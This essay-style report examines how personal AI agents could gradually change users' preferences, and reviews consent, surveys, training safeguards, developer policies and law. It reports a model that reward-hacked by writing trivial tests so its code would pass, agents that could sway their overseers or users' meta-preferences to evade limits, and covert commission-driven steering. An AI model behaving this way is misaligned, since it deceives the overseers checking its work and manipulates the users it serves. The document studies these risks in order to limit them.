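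Tom could consent to some methods and not others, for example by accepting a companion that asks about his day but not one that says it will miss him. He could also name a warning sign at the start, such as seeing his daughter less than once a week. If that happened, the companion would remind him what he had said and ask whether he wanted to continue. He might have good reasons to say yes, but he would decide knowing the standard he had set.

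People who use a shopping agent usually consent to purchases without thinking about their tastes. Suppose Priya lets an agent buy her groceries. She can reject any item, and each order seems harmless. After a year she prefers the brands the agent chose, but there was never an obvious moment to ask her whether she agreed to that change. The company may have been unable to warn her in detail because it didn't know which of her tastes would change. Deleting the agent's notes would not bring back her old tastes.

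Priya's consent would have to depend mainly on the agent's method. She could agree to an agent that ranks products by price and by how much she liked them before, and refuse one that ranks them by commission. The first agent might still change what she likes, but not because a seller paid for it. Ashton and Franklin also suggest showing people what a system believes they like, so that they can correct it. This would help Priya notice some changes, and it would have let Joel delete the note about swimming.

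### Where the conditions fail

No developer can foresee everything that years with an agent might change. If a vague warning that "this product may change you" were enough, people would end up consenting to almost anything, but if every change had to be listed, no useful agent could obtain consent. A compromise is to ask for consent to change in one part of life and ask again before going further. Alice could allow her coach to influence what she eats but not how she votes. But effects spread in unplanned ways, and if Alice changes her diet, she may also drift away from friends she used to meet for pizza.

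Asking for consent again later doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent may itself have caused the person to approve. If the soothing assistant asked Alice after a year whether she was happy with it, she would sincerely say yes. It could show her what she had originally asked for and why. That would help if she had merely forgotten, but less if she now thought she had been silly to worry.

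A system could also get round the conditions by changing how people want to change. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender required to respect people's meta-preferences might influence those first and then change their other preferences with permission. They say nobody knows how easy this would be. Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary ones, which offers some protection, but an agent that works for someone for years would have a long time to shift them.

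An agent that asks for consent can influence the answer through its choice of wording and timing. People may also approve by reflex if it asks often.

These failures make consent weak evidence that a change was good for someone, especially if she gave it after the influence began. But requiring consent can still rule out the second version of Alice's story, in which the assistant used a method she never accepted to do the opposite of what she asked.

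### What people say they want from AI

People who mention AI influence mostly oppose it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, June 2026) analyzed answers from PRISM, an existing survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey asked participants to describe in a few sentences how an AI should always behave. They rejected influencing users more often than any other trait, with 265 people (18%) opposing it and 12 (about 1%) wanting it. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias from designers, companies, governments or religious bodies.

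Notably, many people raised influence even though the question didn't mention it. Many of the other 81% or so may not have thought of it, so they didn't necessarily accept influence. The influence category also included objections to biased answers, so not all of the 18% in it were worried about an AI changing what they want. Sorting the answers into categories was partly subjective too, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately.

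Opinions were more divided on the features that could make an agent influential. There were 131 people in favour of an AI seeming human and 76 against. Customisation, which covered adapting to both the situation and the user, had 183 supporters and 17 opponents. Someone may want an agent to know her well but leave her opinions alone, though the first could make the second harder.

Many participants attached conditions to their answers, for example that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that the usual training method, in which people choose the better of two replies, can't capture such conditions. The survey had no question about influence that people had requested, so it doesn't show how many of those who rejected influence would object to the coach Alice originally asked for.

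## Whether design and law can limit unwanted influence

Developers can train an agent so that it has less incentive to change its user, and governments can ban some methods of influence. These measures work best against brief, visible manipulation and worst against slow changes in what someone values. Suppose Priya's shopping agent falsely tells her that a cereal has no added sugar. Anyone can check that claim. If the agent instead ranks brands that pay commission slightly higher every week, an auditor could find the bias by comparing many orders. But if the agent is honest and neutral, and after five years of its help Priya has stopped caring about cooking, which she used to love, there may be nothing wrong with any single order.

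### Shorter horizons

A horizon of one step removes the gain from making a user easier to please next month, though not from flattering her today, and it gives up long-term planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to recover some of the planning. Training counts only the current step, but an overseer adds points for actions that seem likely to help later:

score = immediate reward + overseer's approval

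The overseer can be a person or another AI, but must judge each action by predicting its effects, without seeing how it turned out.

An overseer could change how Diana's personal trainer acts by adjusting the scores it uses. When Diana is tired, she rates being nudged to exercise −100 and being left alone +10, so a trainer that plans only one step ahead leaves her alone. If the overseer adds 150 points for the nudge, the nudge scores 50 and the trainer nudges her. The same overseer would presumably add nothing for showing Bob conspiracy content, which would still score −100. Diana's and Bob's ratings are identical, so only the overseer's judgment distinguishes the two cases.

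In one of the paper's experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so trivial code would pass. This resembles making a user easier to please, because the model lowered the standard it would later be judged by. With MONA, the model scored lower on the training measure but much higher on separate, high-quality tests. When the overseer's approval depended on real outcomes, cheating over several steps could return.

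That last result creates a difficulty for personal agents. MONA depends on what Silver and Sutton criticise as "prejudgement", so a developer can't have its full protection and also train on long-term results, as Silver and Sutton propose. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA may miss excellent strategies that its overseer can't understand. Their example is a move by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They thought the AI systems of early 2025 posed risks too limited to justify using MONA on them.

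The agent can still gain by influencing the overseer. If Bob, the user, is the overseer, he would approve of more conspiracy content once he came to believe it.

### Penalties for changing preferences

A developer could instead predict how a system will change people and penalize it for unwanted changes. Carroll and colleagues tried this in 2022 with simulated feeds. Their method trains a neural network on records of what people saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how the same people's preferences would change under a new feed.

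The feed's reward adds three scores for the items that users pick. The first uses their preferences at the time, the second uses their initial preferences, and the third uses the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. A feed that turned a keen cook into a football fan could score well on her new preferences but would score badly on the other two measures.

The researchers trained feeds with short and long horizons, with and without the two extra scores, which act as a penalty for changing people:

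| Score | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Short horizon, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon feed was the most engaging, but its items were worth nothing to users by their original standards. The penalty reduced the feed's engagement by about 30% and more than doubled its total score.

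The higher total is weak evidence that the users were better off, because the researchers had trained the penalised feeds to increase that total. It does show that a feed can keep most of its engagement while changing people much less. The method also worked when the feed trained on the network's predictions instead of on the simulated users. The network overestimated the total for the feed without a penalty, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, but still ranked that feed well below the penalised one.

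Real people would be harder to predict than the simulated users, whom Carroll and colleagues designed so that a long-horizon feed would gain by changing them. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it captures the preferences behind immediate choices rather than long-term preferences, so it could miss a change in Priya's values that had little effect on her weekly orders.

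The penalty would also apply when Alice's health coach made the changes she asked for. The developer would have to exempt such changes and decide how far each exemption extended.

### Removing the gain from changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes a method that tries to stop an agent from benefiting from changes to what the paper calls "delicate" parts of the world, rather than limiting the changes themselves. These parts are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs.

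The paper illustrates the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The new method scores every plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Under that assumption, the short path earns 0 even if the agent pushes the person, so the agent takes the long path.

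But the agent has not learned to care about the person. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

The method would score conspiracy content using the opinions Bob would have developed without it, so the system would gain nothing by converting him. The designers have to decide how to determine those hypothetical opinions. They could use Bob's initial opinions, which risks reward lock-in, or estimate how his opinions would have changed under a system the designers trust.

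The researchers tested the method on the simulated news feed that Krueger and colleagues had used. They scored each feed as if readers' interests had stayed the same, or had changed in some harmless way, and used those scores to select among feeds. Readers' interests then drifted less, the feeds' predictions were about as accurate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger's remedy of rotating feeds among groups of readers slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end.

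But the new method didn't stop the drift, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a random feed changed them somewhat. So an agent may still change people as a side effect, even if training no longer rewards it for doing so. The method addresses Russell's argument about incentives much better than it addresses the argument that preferences will drift even when no agent is trying to change them.

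According to the paper, removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate thing is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Political beliefs might be stable, since people hear arguments from many directions. Priya's interest in cooking seems less stable if one agent plans most of her meals.

Influence is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened if an agent had acted for months and its user had not responded. The paper notes that experiments can't determine the score beyond a single step without further assumptions, so developers would have to rely on simulations or approximations.

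### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a direct limit on how far an agent may change someone, which they call bounded influence. It compares the person's expected preferences with the agent to those she would have under a baseline:

gap(t) = d(E[θ_t with the agent], E[θ_t under the baseline])

Here θ_t is the state of her preferences at time t, E is the expected value, and d measures the distance between the two. The rule then sets two limits:

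gap(t) ≤ δ at every step, and gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

The first limit, δ, caps the gap at any one time. The second, B, is a budget for all the gaps added together.

As an invented example, suppose Priya's liking for ready meals starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. With her agent it rises by 2 points a month and reaches 48 after four months. The cap is 10 and the budget is 24. Whether the agent has broken the rule depends on what it is compared with:

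| Baseline | Her liking in months 1 to 4 under the baseline | Gaps | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes stay the same | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | Allowed |
| She shops alone and sees advertisements | 42, 44, 46, 48 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Allowed |
| A dietitian helps her | 38, 36, 34, 32 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 40 | Forbidden |

The agent does the same thing in each row. Its developer would have good reason to compare it with advertisements, while a health campaigner might prefer to compare it with the dietitian. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on context. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational system, and that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's existing path is harmful, as in addiction.

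Because the formula counts the gap every month, a lasting change keeps using up the budget. If the agent raised Priya's liking by 2 points once and never affected it again, that one change would use up all 24 points in a year. An agent that worked for her for ten years would need a far larger budget or would have to leave almost no lasting effect.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the distance from the baseline. If the baseline stayed at 40, Priya's liking could fall from 49 to 31 in a single month without exceeding a cap of 10. To limit speed, the cap would also have to apply to the change from one month to the next.

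Expected values can also hide influence. If an agent were equally likely to raise Priya's liking by 20 points or lower it by 20, its expected effect would be zero, so it would satisfy both limits. The rule would need to compare the whole range of possible outcomes, not just their average.

Kanwal and Tran offer the rule as a sketch and have not tested it. They leave others to settle the baseline, the budget and how to measure preferences. They combine the rule with other constraints, including one that an agent should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. That constraint would rule out the false claim about sugar, even though the claim might use very little of the budget.

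### What developers have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the revision of 29 October 2026, which reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also adds guidance on how models should use memories and past conversations to judge what someone wants. This guidance is relevant to notes like "does not enjoy swimming", which Joel's agent treated as a fact about him.

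Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec addressed manipulation more directly. One version, copied on CSDN, committed OpenAI to not letting its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them in pursuit of an agenda.

These documents describe OpenAI's aims, but the company says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Many cases of influence on values are difficult, because an honest suggestion, such as a ready meal on a busy evening, is usually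 just helpful.

OpenAI's testing is also limited. In 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks, and left the matter to its usage rules, the Model Spec and investigations of misuse. After withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Such tests can detect flattering answers, but they can't detect gradual changes in the people who receive them.

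Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic uses it to produce training data and to rank Claude's responses, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. The constitution tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

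The constitution also accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. This standard is sensible for someone who wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. It protects people less if years of reliance have changed what they would endorse.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to report failures in its system cards, which are documents about its models. The tests Anthropic has reported include measures of sycophancy and an inconclusive trial of an influence campaign on simulated targets. Neither follows real users long enough to detect a change in their values.

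Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for extra safeguards when a model reaches a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. DeepMind tests for this partly through experiments with people. In studies published in 2026, with about 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India, the number of manipulative tactics a model used didn't reliably predict how much it influenced them, so searching transcripts for manipulative language is a poor way to measure influence.

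DeepMind's threshold is better suited to propaganda campaigns than to personal agents. An agent that slowly made millions of people like ready meals more might always stay far below it.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest ban on manipulation. Under Article 5, which took effect in February 2025, companies may not sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

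- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The same article also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

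The harm condition excludes many cases. The false claim about sugar could meet it if Priya had diabetes, but probably not otherwise. Paying slightly too much for groceries every week probably wouldn't meet it either, even if the agent arranged this deliberately.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The definition of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions influence that takes place over several exchanges and that people can't detect. But it concerns influence on large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it resembles DeepMind's threshold more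 than a consumer protection rule.

British consumer law prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that lead the average consumer to make a different decision about a purchase. It doesn't require significant harm, so it could cover both the false claim about sugar and an undisclosed preference for brands that pay commission. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the law, published work on AI agents and consumers in 2026. It says existing law applies to agents, and that a business is responsible for what its agent does, as it would be for an employee. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

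*Building Consumer Agency*, from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, calls for agents to have a "duty of loyalty" to their users. It distinguishes agents that work for people from those that work on them, for example by steering users towards products with higher margins. Such a legal duty could prohibit this steering even if everything the agent said was true and it disclosed any commission.

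In the US, several states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar aims and requires a reminder every three hours to take a break if the company knows the user is a child. California legislators dropped an earlier provision against giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. Washington's law, passed in 2026 and effective from January 2027, bans some methods of keeping children attached, such as having the chatbot pretend to be distressed when a child wants to leave.

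These laws would do little for Tom, the widower who signed up for a companion. He already knows it isn't human, and he could become dependent on it without being suicidal. Washington's approach is more relevant to him because it restricts the methods that create attachment, but those restrictions protect only minors.

### Rules about behaviour and changes in preference

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) argues that a law against distorting people's behaviour can miss changes in preference that affect behaviour much later. The paper discusses a draft of the Act, but the final version of Article 5 also requires an effect on behaviour.

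Suppose an investment agent spends a year making a client fonder of risk. Two years later, without consulting it, she puts her pension into a few risky shares. When she decides, she understands the dangers and nobody is manipulating her. The decision looks informed and free, although she would not have made it without the agent's earlier influence.

The paper proposes banning AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. The ban would let a regulator act before the client moved her pension. It would also recognise that changing what someone wants can wrong her even if she never loses money.

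The Act's introductory text does mention harms that accumulate over time, at least where a system exploits people's vulnerabilities. The client's changed attitude to risk also eventually affected her behaviour. The main obstacle would be proving that the agent caused the change, which requires knowing how she would have invested without the agent.

A ban on distorting preferences would face the same difficulty sooner and with less evidence, because tastes, unlike purchases, usually leave no record. It would also need a way to tell distortion from ordinary influence. The paper defines preferences to include any mental process that makes someone like or dislike something, so even a good restaurant recommendation changes them.

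The word "purposefully" would narrow the ban, but might exclude changes that nobody intended. The paper proposes judging a system's purpose by how it acts. A system would have a purpose if it had other options, could recognise the outcome, predicted that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. This test could cover an agent that learned in training to exploit its users, without requiring proof that an employee had planned it. It wouldn't cover the honest shopping agent that left Priya with no interest in cooking.

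Even when a breach is clear, it may be unclear who is responsible. An agent can combine one company's model with another's harness, plus tools and memory from elsewhere. EU law gives separate duties to companies that provide AI systems and companies that use them. These roles fit such combinations badly, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on a workshop of 30 experts, who argued that manipulation and sycophancy should count as breaches in their own right, as security failures do. If Priya's agent favoured one brand, the cause could be the model's training, a seller's web page or a note in the agent's memory from last year, and each might be a different company's responsibility.

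### What each measure could detect

Some of these measures are not meant to detect anything. A shorter horizon and a path-specific objective change what training rewards, and a developer could use both without ever finding out whether users had changed. The others vary in how much time and evidence they need:

| Measure | One false claim | A steady bias | Drift over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon with approval | Only if the overseer notices | Only if the overseer notices | No, but planning it earns no reward |
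| Penalty for changing preferences | No | Yes, if it changes predicted preferences | Only as far ahead as predictions are reliable |
| Path-specific objective | No | No | No, but causing it earns no reward |
| Influence budget | Only with a separate rule on factual errors | Yes, if preferences are measurable | Yes, with good measurements and an agreed baseline |
| Developers' current tests | Often | Sometimes, across many conversations | No |
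| Article 5 of the AI Act | Yes, if it causes significant harm | Yes, if it causes significant harm | In principle, but very hard to prove |
| UK consumer law | Yes, if it affects a purchase | Yes, if it affects purchases | Very hard to prove |
| State laws on companions | Mainly claims to be human | Some methods used on children | No |

A consistent bias in an agent's recommendations is the most promising target for regulators. They could send the agent thousands of invented shopping requests, change only which brand pays commission, and see whether the recommendations change. This test requires no private data and no theory of what people really want. It would work less well on an agent that behaves differently once it has data about a user, unless the testers also supplied a convincing user history.

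Someone would have to follow real users for years to detect drift in their preferences. Jenkins and colleagues describe a conflict between holding agents accountable and protecting privacy, because the logs investigators need can become a form of surveillance. An inspector who wanted to know why Priya had stopped cooking might need to read years of her messages. The experts suggest keeping less sensitive logs and restricting who can open them. This would help with a particular complaint, but Priya may never make one.

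A permanent version of the randomised trials described earlier would be less intrusive. A company could keep a few consenting users on an agent with no memory or personalised suggestions, and give independent researchers only the totals from a yearly survey. The plainer version would bring in less revenue, and the company might learn something it would rather not publish, so few companies are likely to do this voluntarily. None of the laws described here requires it.
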